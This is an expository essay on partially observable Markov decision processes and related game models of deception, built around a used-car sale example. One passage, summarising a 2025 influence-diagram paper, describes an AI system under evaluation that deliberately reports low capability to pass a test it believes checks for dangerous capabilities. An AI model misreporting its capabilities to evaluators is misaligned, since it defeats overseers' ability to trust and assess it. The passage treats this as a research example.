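# Partially observable Markov decision processes as models of deception and private information among agents

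## Hidden states, observations and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of one agent that chooses actions over time without seeing the true state of the world. The agent receives observations that depend on the hidden state only probabilistically. For example, a sensor can misread, or one symptom can fit two diseases. The agent uses its observations to work out how probable each state is, and it acts on those probabilities. Control engineers and operations researchers developed the model from the 1960s on, for problems such as when to stop a machine for repair. Researchers have since extended it to several agents who know different things, which lets them study how one agent can mislead another. The extensions keep most of the single-agent mathematics, but difficulties arise because observations can come from another agent, which, unlike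 a gauge, may well have an interest in what the observer does next.

In a simple example, a buyer is offered a used car from a market where 40% of the cars are good and the rest are bad, and the buyer can't tell them apart. Buying a good car is worth 1 to the buyer, buying a bad one is worth −1, and declining is worth 0. The buyer can pay a mechanic to test the car, and the verdict is right 80% of the time for both good and bad cars. The seller knows whether the car is good but, for now, says nothing.

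### From Markov decision processes to POMDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking that action in that state. The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, nothing that happened earlier affects what happens next.

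That assumption keeps the agent's task manageable. A policy, meaning a rule that gives the agent's action, needs only one entry per state. The best achievable value of each state satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

which is to say that the agent picks the action with the best sum of immediate reward and expected future value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later. It has a second reading: the discounted total equals the reward the agent would expect if the whole process stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ.

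Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, borrows the image of a frog jumping between lily pads to describe an MDP. In a POMDP, the pond is covered in fog, so the frog is unsure which pad it is on but can gather some information before it jumps. Formally, a POMDP adds to the MDP a set of possible observations Ω and an observation model O, where O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. In the buyer's problem, the parts are as follows.

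| Part | Meaning | The buyer's problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | good car, bad car, and an end state for when the matter is closed |
| A | actions | order a test, buy, decline |
| T | transition probabilities | a test leaves the car as it was; buying or declining leads to the end state |
| R | rewards | +1 or −1 for buying, 0 for declining, minus the fee for a test |
| Ω | observations | favourable result, unfavourable result, or nothing (after buying or declining) |
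| O | observation probabilities | a test result matches the car with probability 0.8 |
| γ | discount factor | 1, because the problem is over in a few steps |

The agent also needs a prior belief, here a probability of 0.4 that the car is good. Ordering a test and buying the car are both ordinary actions in the model, because a POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues count this as one of its strengths, since in general every action both changes the world and gives the agent information about it, as when a robot drives into a wall and learns where the wall is.

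### How a belief changes

The agent has to keep track of its uncertainty, so it maintains a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state s given everything the agent has seen and done. The latest observation alone is not enough, because a robot that relied on it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. The most probable state is not enough either, because it leaves out the degree of uncertainty. A buyer who gives the car a 40% chance of being good and a buyer who gives it 5% would both name "bad" as the most probable state, but a test could change only the first buyer's mind.

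Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. Bayes' rule gives its new belief in any state s′:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

Once the new state and the action are fixed, the old belief has no further bearing on the observation, so the first factor is simply O(o | s′, a). The second factor adds up all the ways in which the world could have reached s′, which gives Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s). The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Hence

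b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

From right to left, b(s) is the probability the agent assigned to state s before acting, T updates the belief to account for the action, and O then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the probability of those that don't.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate all the factors in the belief update with a corridor of four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three cells look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the robot in place. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each ordinary cell and moves east. The transition step alone gives about 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The robot then does not see the goal, which rules out the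 third cell, and rescaling gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the last cell is 0.736. The robot learns a good deal from two identical observations because it also knows which actions it took.

The transition step leaves the belief unchanged because a test does not alter the car. A favourable result has weight 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 under "good" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 under "bad". The belief that the car is good therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.727. An unfavourable result lowers it from 0.4 to 0.08 / 0.56 = 0.143.

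### Why the belief can replace the history

The history of actions and observations grows with every step, so a policy that had to cover every possible history would soon be unmanageable. The belief stays the same size and, for a single agent who knows the model, keeps everything in the history that is relevant to future decisions. For example, if the two tests err independently, a favourable result followed by an unfavourable one returns the buyer's belief to exactly 0.4, and the buyer then has the same prospects as one who has seen no tests.

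Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state that a summary of the history can replace it without loss if the summary is enough to predict the next reward and the summary's own next value. The belief meets both conditions. The expected reward of an action is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by b(s). The chance of each next observation follows from b, T and O, and each observation leads to one definite new belief. The POMDP therefore becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the agent always knows which belief it holds. For example, ordering a test at 0.4 moves the buyer to 0.727 with probability 0.44 and to 0.143 with probability 0.56. The average of the two, weighted by these probabilities, is still 0.4, because a buyer who expected a test to raise or lower the belief on average should have moved it already. The belief MDP has infinitely many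 states even with only two kinds of car, which is one reason such models are hard to solve.

Sinha and Mahajan also note that an agent's belief depends on the actions it took but not on the policy that selected them, which is easy to overlook in the single-agent case. Two buyers with different plans who both ordered a test and got a favourable result hold the same belief, 0.727.

All of this assumes that the agent has the right model. A belief computed from correct transition and observation probabilities matches the real frequencies, so the expected reward is real too. Kaelbling and colleagues make this point in response to the objection that the agent in a belief MDP seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Such a belief is *calibrated*, meaning that 72.7% of the cars to which the buyer assigns 0.727 are in fact good. If the mechanic is really right only 55%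 of the time, the buyer still computes 0.727, but only about 45% of those cars are good, and a buyer who trusts the favourable results loses money on them.

Assuming that the agent knows the model is a strong assumption. Monahan distinguishes POMDPs, in which only the current state is uncertain, from related work in which the decision maker must also learn the transition probabilities. Sinha and Mahajan point out that a learning agent without a model cannot compute the belief and must use something cruder, such as a window of its most recent observations, which in general gives up the guarantee of optimality. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) applies the belief update to planning with large language models, and notes that the standard solution methods it reviews need either the model or a simulator of it.

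### Where the model came from

Several people arrived at these ideas within a few years of each other. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Striebel with the proof that the belief is sufficient for a wide class of control problems. Later accounts more often start with Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Åström had joined IBM's Nordic Laboratory in Stockholm in 1961, and his history *Early Control Development in Sweden* (2007) describes the laboratory's work on running a paper mill by computer.

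Operations researchers then adopted the model. According to Monahan, Sondik's thesis was the first work to deal with the computational difficulties. Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) gave an algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps left and applied it to machine maintenance. By 1982, Monahan could also list quality control and internal auditing as uses. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the model in the 1990s. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994) presented it as a formal basis for AI planning and offered a faster algorithm, because the three had found existing ones highly inefficient. Their longer 1998 paper gave the field the notation used here.

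### What a test is worth

With no test, the buyer declines, because declining is worth 0 and buying at the prior is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. More generally, buying at belief b is worth 2b − 1, so buying is better than declining only when b is above one half.

A test changes this because the buyer can act on its result. After an unfavourable one the belief is 0.143 and the buyer declines. After a favourable one the belief is 0.727 and buying is worth 0.727 − 0.273, or about 0.455. That happens 44% of the time, so the plan "test, then buy only if the result is favourable" is worth 0.20 per car before the fee. Since the buyer would otherwise have declined and received 0, the most the test is worth is 0.20. (Setting the plan against the −0.2 of buying blind would give 0.40, but nobody sensible was going to buy blind.)

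At starting belief b, the same plan is worth 0.8b − 0.2(1 − b), or b − 0.2. Plotted against b, this value is a straight line, as are the values of declining at once and buying at once. The buyer's best value at each belief is the highest of the three lines. If the test is free, declining at once is best below 0.2, buying at once is best above 0.8, and testing is best in between. A fee for the test lowers the testing line and narrows that range from both ends.

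Smallwood and Sondik showed that this shape is general. With a finite number of steps left, the optimal value is a piecewise linear, convex function of the belief, and each linear piece corresponds to one conditional plan. Convexity means that the value at an uncertain belief is at most the weighted average of the values at certainty. Information can therefore raise the agent's expected value by moving its belief closer to certainty, where it can choose its action with more confidence. Information is worth nothing when no result could change the choice. At the prior of 0.4, a mechanic who is right with probability q is worth q − 0.6 to the buyer if q is above 0.6, and nothing otherwise, though the verdicts can still carry information.

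The value of a second test depends on the result of the first. After a favourable result, a second independent test is worth about 0.07, because it may keep the buyer from buying a bad car. After an unfavourable result, it is worth nothing, because even a favourable second result only brings the belief back to 0.4, and the buyer still declines.

The tiger problem, the best-known example in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper, concerns how long an agent should gather information before acting. The agent faces two doors. Opening the one that hides a tiger gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door with no information is worth −45 on average. After one growl on the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5 because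 the penalty is so much larger than the reward. When the problem repeats indefinitely, with the tiger placed at random after each opening, the best policy for an agent that initially considers both doors equally likely is to listen until it has heard two more growls on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required lead grows to five.

### When the seller speaks

Now suppose the seller says "good" or "bad" before the buyer decides. The buyer can treat this word as another observation, and the update formula still holds, but the buyer doesn't know what value to use for O. The mechanic's 0.8 depends on the mechanic's skill and equipment. The buyer can check it against past cars, and it stays the same whatever the buyer does with the results. The probability that the seller calls a bad car "good", however, is part of the seller's policy. The seller gains 1 from any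 sale and chooses that policy anticipating the buyer's response. If the buyer treats the seller's word as being as reliable as the mechanic's test, "good" raises the belief to 0.727 and leads to a purchase, so the seller does best to call every car "good". The word then carries no information, the correct belief after hearing it is still 0.4, and the buyer loses 0.2 per car on average.

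## Choosing a model for agents with private information

Because the seller chooses what to say, a model of the sale has to treat the seller as a second agent with its own information and reward. Several extensions of the POMDP do this, and game theory has alternatives that sometimes do it better.

### Why this family suits deception

A model of deception has to distinguish what is true, what each agent sees and what each agent believes. Models in the POMDP family represent these separately as states, observations and beliefs. When a seller calls a bad car good, the state is "bad" and the buyer's observation is the word "good". The buyer's belief that the car is good could range from 0.4 to 1, depending on how honest the buyer thinks the seller is. With only the state and the statement, a modeller could tell that the statement was false, but not whether it misled anyone.

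The family also lets one agent's action change another agent's evidence. The observation probabilities depend on what all the agents do, so lying, planting a clue and keeping quiet are ordinary actions, like ordering a test. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) notes that in games where one player sees everything, that player's actions affect what the other observes, and so what the other believes.

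Finally, these models run over time, so an agent can build trust and exploit it later. Suppose half of all sellers are honest and the rest say whatever pays best. A seller's honesty is a *type*, a hidden and usually fixed fact about an agent. A seller offers the same buyer two cars in turn, and the first sale is worth 1 to the seller and the second is worth 3. The buyer learns a car's true condition after buying it. A dishonest seller whose first car is bad could call it good and collect 1, but the buyer would then ignore what the seller says about the second car and decline it. If the seller instead admits that the first car is bad, the seller loses that sale but looks as honest as before, and can then call the second car good whatever its condition. The buyer knows that sellers call every good car and half of the bad ones "good", so the buyer's belief that the second car is good rises to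 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.571. The buyer therefore buys it, and the dishonest seller earns 3 by telling the truth about the first car instead of 1 by lying.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that giving up an immediate reward to hide one's type has no counterpart in single-agent problems. A lone agent may give up reward to learn something, but it has no other agent to hide its type from.

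### Freezing the other agents

The simplest option is to keep the single-agent POMDP and treat everyone else's policy as a fixed part of the environment. If the buyer knows that the seller calls every good car and half of the bad ones "good", the buyer can treat the seller's word as an observation with O("good" | good) = 1 and O("good" | bad) = 0.5. Buying whenever the seller says "good" is then worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per car. If the seller's policy depends on past events, the hidden state has to include whatever the seller remembers, but the single-agent method still applies.

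Garrido-Merchán says this reduction is correct when the opponent is frozen but incorrect when all the agents are changing at once during training, although people often use it to justify single-agent methods in that case. In the car sale, a seller who adapts will soon call every bad car good, and the buyer's gain of 0.1 per car becomes a loss of 0.2.

Freezing the other party's policy is reasonable when that party can't adapt, for example because it is a program that nobody is updating. A modeller can also test a finished policy by freezing it, computing the best response to it, and seeing how much an opponent would gain from that response.

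### Partially observable stochastic games

If every agent can respond, the general model is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG: several agents with separate observations and separate rewards. It consists of

- a set of agents 1, …, n and a set of states S;
- a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Ωᵢ for each agent i;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) now lists the actions of all the agents;
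- observation probabilities O(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a) for what the agents see together;
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent;
- an initial distribution b₀ over the states, and a discount factor γ.

Agent i's policy gives the probability of each action, given the history of its own actions and observations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the environment determines what each observation contains, which may or may not include the other agents' actions. In the car sale, the state can include the car's condition and the seller's type. The seller observes both, while the buyer observes what the seller says and perhaps the mechanic's verdict.

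The POSG lacks the convenient belief state of the single-agent model. A buyer facing a mechanic needed only a belief about the car, but a buyer facing a seller also has to predict the seller's next action, which depends on observations the buyer hasn't seen. The buyer therefore needs a joint belief about the state and the seller's history. The seller has the same problem with the buyer, so each has to consider what the other believes, and what the other believes about that. Garrido-Merchán states that in general no finite summary is sufficient, and this makes the POSG much harder to solve.

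### When the agents share a reward

A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a POSG in which all the agents have the same reward function. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) uses it for fully cooperative teams. One example is a group of robots that collect rubbish in an office. Each robot knows its own battery level but not the others', and it sees only the bins nearby. The robots can share important information, but constant messages would waste energy and could overload the wireless network.

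The modeller can look for the joint policy that is best for the team when the agents share a reward. When their rewards are separate, usually no joint policy is best for everyone, so theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A team's best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but a team can also reach an equilibrium that is much worse.

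A shared reward rules out lying to a teammate for private gain, because there is no private gain to be had. If the buyer and the seller belonged to one firm and both received the buyer's reward, a seller who passed off a bad car as good would lose 1 as well. A Dec-POMDP is therefore the wrong model for a swindle between its own agents. (It can represent a team that deceives an outsider, provided the outsider's policy is a fixed part of the environment.)

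Teammates may still have good reasons not to use or share what they know. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers and a victim who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time and must then enter a door. The team scores 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of −20, following the signals averages −0.4, so the rescuers do better by ignoring them and agreeing on a door in advance, which averages 0. With a penalty of −2, following the signals averages 5.36 and is better than agreeing in advance.

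If the first rescuer announces a signal before the two choose, and both follow it, they average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A planner who saw both signals would achieve the same average. The second rescuer's signal adds nothing, because when the two signals disagree, the victim is equally likely to be behind either door. If sending a message reduces the reward, the second rescuer should withhold that signal, even when it contradicts the announcement.

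Distortion can help a team when the listener can't adapt. If the buyer in the shared firm follows a rigid rule of buying only cars described as "excellent", a seller with a merely good car does best to call it excellent, and both gain 1. So false or missing messages in a Dec-POMDP are not evidence of a conflict of interest.

### When one agent sees everything

In many deceptions one party knows almost everything and the other knows little. A one-sided POSG models this with two players, one who sees everything and one who sees only part. In Horák and colleagues' version, the players act simultaneously at each stage, and the informed player is uncertain only about the other's current action. The informed player has seen everything the other has seen and can work out the other's belief exactly. This stops the regress of beliefs about beliefs, and the value of the game depends only on the uninformed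 player's belief about the state.

In one example, an attacker moves through a computer network towards a target. The defender places a decoy on one connection at a time and learns only whether the attacker ran into it. The state is the set of machines the attacker controls, which the attacker knows and the defender has to infer.

Most work on one-sided POSGs also assumes the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) therefore scores the uninformed player's policy by its expected reward against the worst possible opponent. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) proves that an equilibrium exists for a closely related class of zero-sum games, so each game in that class has a definite value.

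The car sale fits this model only in part. Both parties gain when a good car is sold, so the game is not zero-sum. A zero-sum solver would still give the buyer a cautious policy, but one computed against a seller who wants to keep good cars out of the buyer's hands. The information may not be one-sided either. If the mechanic reports to the buyer in private, the seller doesn't know whether the buyer's belief is 0.727 or 0.143, so modeling the sale requires a general POSG. If the seller gets a copy of the report, the one-sided model is enough.

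### The outside view and the inside view

There are two ways to use a model with several agents. In the outside view, the modeler looks at all the agents together to find which combination of policies is stable, or in equilibrium. In the inside view, the modeler works out what one agent should do, given its model of the others. Sonu (2015), in a dissertation on the inside view, describes the goal as finding the best policy for one agent among others whose goals may conflict with its own.

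The interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) is the main model for the inside view, in which one agent faces a decision problem whose hidden state includes models of the other agents. In *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts*, Doshi (2012) describes the Dec-POMDP and the I-POMDP as complementary, and as the two general frameworks on which research has converged.

The two views can lead to different decisions about the same car. Suppose there is a single sale and every seller says whatever pays best. On the outside view, the seller's word carries no information in equilibrium, so the buyer declines. On the inside view, the decision depends on how honest the buyer thinks sellers are. A buyer who believes that more than a third of them are honest should buy on hearing "good", since the word then raises the buyer's belief that the car is good above one half. If the buyer is wrong and no seller is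 honest, this policy loses 0.2 per car.

The inside view is thus only as good as the agent's model of the others. The outside view doesn't require a guess about the seller, but it assumes that all the players understand the game and correctly anticipate one another's policies. It may also yield several equilibria. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents who score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. One pair may learn to always send the first symbol and another pair to always send the second. Each pair gets a perfect score, but an agent from one pair matched with an agent from the other scores 0.

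The designer of a market or a reporting rule usually needs the outside view, because the rule has to work even when everyone tries to exploit it. Anyone building or advising a single buyer needs the inside view, because real sellers may not play an equilibrium.

### Signalling games

An alternative to these models is the signalling game, which economists use to study private information. A sender with a private type sends one message, and a receiver acts after seeing it. The message may cost the sender something, and the cost can depend on the type. Suppose the seller can offer a warranty that costs 0.2 on a good car and 1.2 on a bad one, and the buyer buys only cars with a warranty. By offering the warranty, the seller makes 0.8 if the car is good but loses 0.2 if it is bad. Only good cars therefore come with a warranty, so the buyer can take it as evidence of a good car without having to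 trust the seller.

If the message is free, economists call it cheap talk, and its value depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's interests align. Garrido-Merchán restates Crawford and Sobel's 1982 result. The state is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the state, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a bias b. In equilibrium, the sender can convey only which of N intervals the state lies in, and N must satisfy 2bN(N − 1) < 1 however large the sender's vocabulary is. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three intervals, a bias of 0.1 allows up to two, and a bias of 0.25 allows only one, so the sender conveys nothing.

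For a single exchange, a signalling game is usually a better model than a POSG. It can give a formula that holds for every bias, whereas a numerical POSG solver must treat each bias separately. A signalling game is less useful when the buyer can order tests between messages, or when the seller has a reputation to protect.

### Extensive-form games

An extensive-form game is a tree of everything that could happen. Each branch is an action or a chance event, and an *information set* groups the points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. In the tree for one car sale, chance picks one of two cars, the seller says one of two words, and the buyer accepts or declines, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 endings. The buyer has two information sets, one for each word.

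*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) shows how closely trees and POSGs are related. Listing all the histories of a POSG produces a tree, and a tree in which players remember what they knew and can keep track of time corresponds to some POSG. The choice between them is therefore mostly a matter of convenience. Trees suit short games, and much of the best work on poker uses them. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards and two players, theorists can calculate that the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand under best play, and may bluff with the worst card at a rate tied to how often they bet with the best. But trees grow quickly as games get longer. A tree for ten car sales in a row has over a billion possible endings, while the description of the POSG stays about the same size.

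The traditional tree also omits information that matters for deception. It records what players can distinguish only when it is their turn, so it loses what they learned while others were moving and whether everyone knew they had learned it. Kovařík and colleagues show that different games can produce the same tree, so the lost information cannot, in general, be recovered. In one hand of limit Texas hold 'em, where one would expect twelve distinct stages of public information, the best existing reconstruction finds five. They propose a slightly modified POSG that labels each observation as public or private.

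They illustrate the difference with a lift from the airport. You may know that a friend would happily pick you up, and the friend may know that you would like a lift, but unless you have talked about it, you should probably take a taxi. Similarly, a seller who watched the buyer read the mechanic's report has little reason to contradict it, while a seller who doesn't know about the report may tell a lie that the buyer sees through.

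### Influence diagrams and the common prior

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, represents a game as a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and each agent's rewards. A link into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it. In the car sale, one link runs from the car's condition to the seller's decision and another from what the seller says to the buyer's decision, but none runs from the condition to the buyer's decision. Researchers can convert MAIDs into game trees and back without changing anyone's expected reward. The graph is more compact than the tree and is often the best choice when there are only a few decisions and the main question is who knows what.

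A standard MAID, like a POSG or a signalling game, assumes a *common prior*, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities and everyone knows this. In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi showed that such a prior can cover uncertainty about another player's goals or abilities, by treating this as uncertainty about the player's type, which chance draws at the start from a distribution that everybody knows.

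Results can depend heavily on this distribution. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent has to respond without knowing whether the newcomer is strong or weak. If 60% of newcomers are strong, the incumbent accommodates all of them, so even a weak newcomer gains 2. If fewer than a third were strong, the incumbent would fight a newcomer of unknown strength, and a weak one that entered would lose 2.

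Agents sometimes disagree about which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends influence diagrams to this case by giving each agent its own diagrams of the game and beliefs about what the others think the game is. In the paper's example, a human evaluates an AI system before deciding whether to deploy it. The human can see the system's true capability and wants to know whether the system reports it honestly. The system wrongly thinks that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and can see only its report. A highly capable system therefore reports low capability, expecting to pass, but the human sees that it lied and refuses to deploy it.

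This outcome is not an equilibrium of the game as either party understands it, because in the human's version the system would do better to be honest, and in the system's version the human would be fooled. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their extended games have Nash equilibria under certain assumptions, but argue that these equilibria are often unrealistic because each agent would have to respond to behaviour that makes no sense given its own beliefs. They instead propose limiting how many layers of belief each agent has and working out best responses from the deepest layer upwards. I-POMDPs use a similar method, but their agents are uncertain only about the state and one another, whereas agents in these extended games can also disagree about the structure of the game.

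### Hypergames

A deceiver may also benefit from a possibility that the victim has never considered. A buyer who has never thought that the mechanic might be bribed in effect gives bribery probability zero. Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever evidence comes in, whereas evidence could raise even a small positive probability.

Hypergames represent this by giving each player a *perceptual game*, the game that the player believes is being played. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, prefer hypergames to games with types because in many deceptions the list of possible types is not public knowledge. They study deception about capabilities, which they distinguish from deception about intentions. In their example, two players compete for a ball on a grid of three rows and five columns. Both can move one cell at a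 time, but the first player can also jump two cells down, and the second player doesn't know this.

The first player has to decide when to stop playing as the opponent expects and switch to the better strategy that the extra move allows. The opponent may notice that something is wrong before discovering what it is, and the first player cannot predict how the opponent will behave in between. Shi and colleagues therefore plan for every way the opponent might react during that period, which gives a guaranteed minimum value for the deception.

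A hypergame is the better model when the deception depends on the victim not knowing that an option exists. The drawback is that the modeller must specify exactly what each player is unaware of, and how a player reacts to an event that is impossible in that player's own game.

### Four questions for choosing

The choice of model usually depends on whether the agents share a reward, what each agent observes, whether they start from a common prior, and whether play is repeated. The last column gives a version of the car sale that fits each model.

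| Model | Shared reward? | Who sees what? | Common prior? | Repeated play? | Car sale that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP with frozen policies | Only one agent's reward matters | The agent sees part | Not needed | Yes, if the others don't adapt | The seller follows a fixed script |
| Dec-POMDP | Yes | Each agent sees part | Yes | Yes | Buyer and seller work for one firm |
| POSG | No | Each agent sees part | Yes | Yes | Many sales, with private reports from the mechanic |
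| One-sided POSG | No, and usually opposed | One player sees everything | Yes | Yes | Many sales, with the seller copied in on every report |
| I-POMDP | Not necessarily | Each agent sees part | Not needed | Yes | Advice for one buyer who is unsure how the seller thinks |
| Signalling game | Not necessarily | The sender knows the type, the receiver sees the message | Yes | No | One sale and one word, or one warranty |
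| Extensive-form game | Either | Information sets specify it | Usually | A few rounds | One sale with a test and some haggling |
| Influence diagram | Either | Links specify it | Yes, except in the 2025 version | A few decisions | One sale, to study who knows what |
| Hypergame | Usually not | One player is unaware of part of the game | No | Either | The buyer has never heard of bribed mechanics |

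A signalling game is enough to model the basic car sale, in which the buyer and seller have different rewards, the seller knows the car's condition, both know that 40% of cars are good, and there is only one sale. If the seller returns with more cars, and the buyer can learn from earlier sales and private tests, the sale becomes a POSG. If the buyer's adviser then doubts that the seller shares the buyer's view of the market, an I-POMDP is the more natural choice.

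## Specifying what each agent observes and what it can say

To model the car sale as a POSG, the modeller has to specify which facts are hidden, what each party sees, and how the seller can affect what the buyer sees. These details determine whether any agent in the model can mislead another.

### Private facts as types

A fact that one agent knows and another doesn't has to be part of the state, or nobody in the model can be uncertain about it. If the fact is a type, and so stays fixed, the modeller replaces each state s with a pair (s, θ), where θ is the type, and never lets θ change:

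T((s′, θ′) | (s, θ), a) = T(s′ | s, θ, a) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise

The initial distribution b₀ then covers types as well as states.

A type can affect what an agent wants, what it can do or what it knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a human and an AI assistant who share a reward function with a fixed parameter θ that only the human observes. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses types for secret team membership. In the party game Mafia, for example, the mafiosi know everyone's role but the villagers don't. Types like these are correlated, so the modeller needs a joint distribution over them. If two of seven players are mafiosi, a villager assigns each of the other six a 1/3 probability of being one. Once one mafioso is exposed, that probability falls to 1/5 for each of the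 remaining five.

A modeller can represent an honest type of seller by removing false statements from its available actions, or by keeping them and adding a penalty for lying. The choice can change the result. With a penalty of 2, the seller stays honest when a lie would win a sale worth 1, but lies when the sale is worth 3.

### What each agent sees

With two agents, the joint observation probabilities of a POSG are O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂). Each agent's own observation model is a *marginal* of these, which the modeller gets by adding up over everything the other agent might have seen:

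O₁(o₁ | s′, a₁, a₂) = Σₒ₂ O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂)

The marginals don't determine the joint probabilities. Suppose the car is bad and the buyer's mechanic sends the seller a copy of the report. Both parties then see an unfavourable report with probability 0.8 and a favourable one with probability 0.2. If the seller instead hires a second, equally good mechanic, both reports are unfavourable with probability 0.64, both are favourable with probability 0.04, and they differ with probability 0.32. In both cases each party has a 0.8 probability of seeing an unfavourable report, so the marginals are the same, but only a seller with a copy knows what the buyer has read. Multiplying the marginals gives the right joint probabilities only when the errors are independent, so Garrido-Merchán doesn't require the joint probabilities to be that product.

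The modeller also has to decide which actions each agent sees. As Kovařík and colleagues note, players may not know which of the others acted. The seller might see the buyer's test and its result, see only that a test took place, or see nothing, and each choice gives a different game. An agent may also observe only part of an action. In hidden-role games, for example, everyone can see which player spoke, but not which team that player was speaking for.

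### Adding a message channel

Emmons and colleagues give a general recipe for adding messages to a model that has none. Let agent 1 be the speaker, agent 2 the listener and M the set of possible messages. The speaker's actions become pairs (a₁, m), the listener's observations become pairs (o₂, m′), and the new observation model is

Ô(o₁, (o₂, m′) | s′, (a₁, m), a₂) = O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) if m′ = m, and 0 otherwise

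The listener receives the speaker's message unaltered, along with its own observation. Transitions and rewards do not depend on the message, which makes it cheap talk. Emmons and colleagues also assume that the message space M is large enough for the speaker to communicate everything it observes.

The modeller still has several choices to make:

- **Whether talking takes up a turn.** *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) allows an agent's action to be a physical act together with a message, or one or the other. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), agents have to choose, so time spent talking is time lost for physical work.
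- **When the message arrives.** In *Joining the Conversation* (2023), it appears in the receiver's observation at the next time step, so the receiver cannot react within the same step.
- **What a message costs.** *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) gives each message a cost and includes a null message, which costs nothing. The cost then enters the reward, and the message is no longer cheap talk.
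- **Who hears it and how much they can say.** Carminati and colleagues compare public announcements with private channels between pairs of players. Every message carries its sender's name, and the model limits both the number of possible messages and the rounds of talk between moves.

Agents can communicate through ordinary actions and observations, so an explicit message channel is convenient but not necessary. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) cites a proof that a Dec-POMDP with penalties for sending messages can be converted into an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

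### Lies and silence

The seller can mislead the buyer by sending a false message, staying silent, making the buyer's signal less informative, or falsifying the reading the buyer relies on. Each needs a different entry in the model.

To define a false message, the modeller first has to say what messages mean. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* points out that messages have no prior meaning when transitions ignore them. If a seller called every good car "bad" and every bad car "good", a buyer who knew this would learn the truth every time. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, deal with this by treating each message as a set of states, namely those in which it is true. The word "good" is then the set {good}, and "it is either good or bad" is the set {good, bad}. With this convention:

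- a speaker in state s sends a *false message* if it sends an m that doesn't contain s;
- a speaker in state s is *silent* if it sends the null message, although it could have sent a true message that rules out at least one other state.

In cheap talk, the speaker has the same messages available in every state, so it can lie. Titova and Zhang instead allow only messages that contain the true state. The seller of a bad car can say "bad" or "either good or bad", but not "good", so the seller can withhold the truth but can't lie. A modeller can rule out lying by changing only which messages are available in each state. In the car sale, this change would expose the bad cars, because every seller with a good car would say so.

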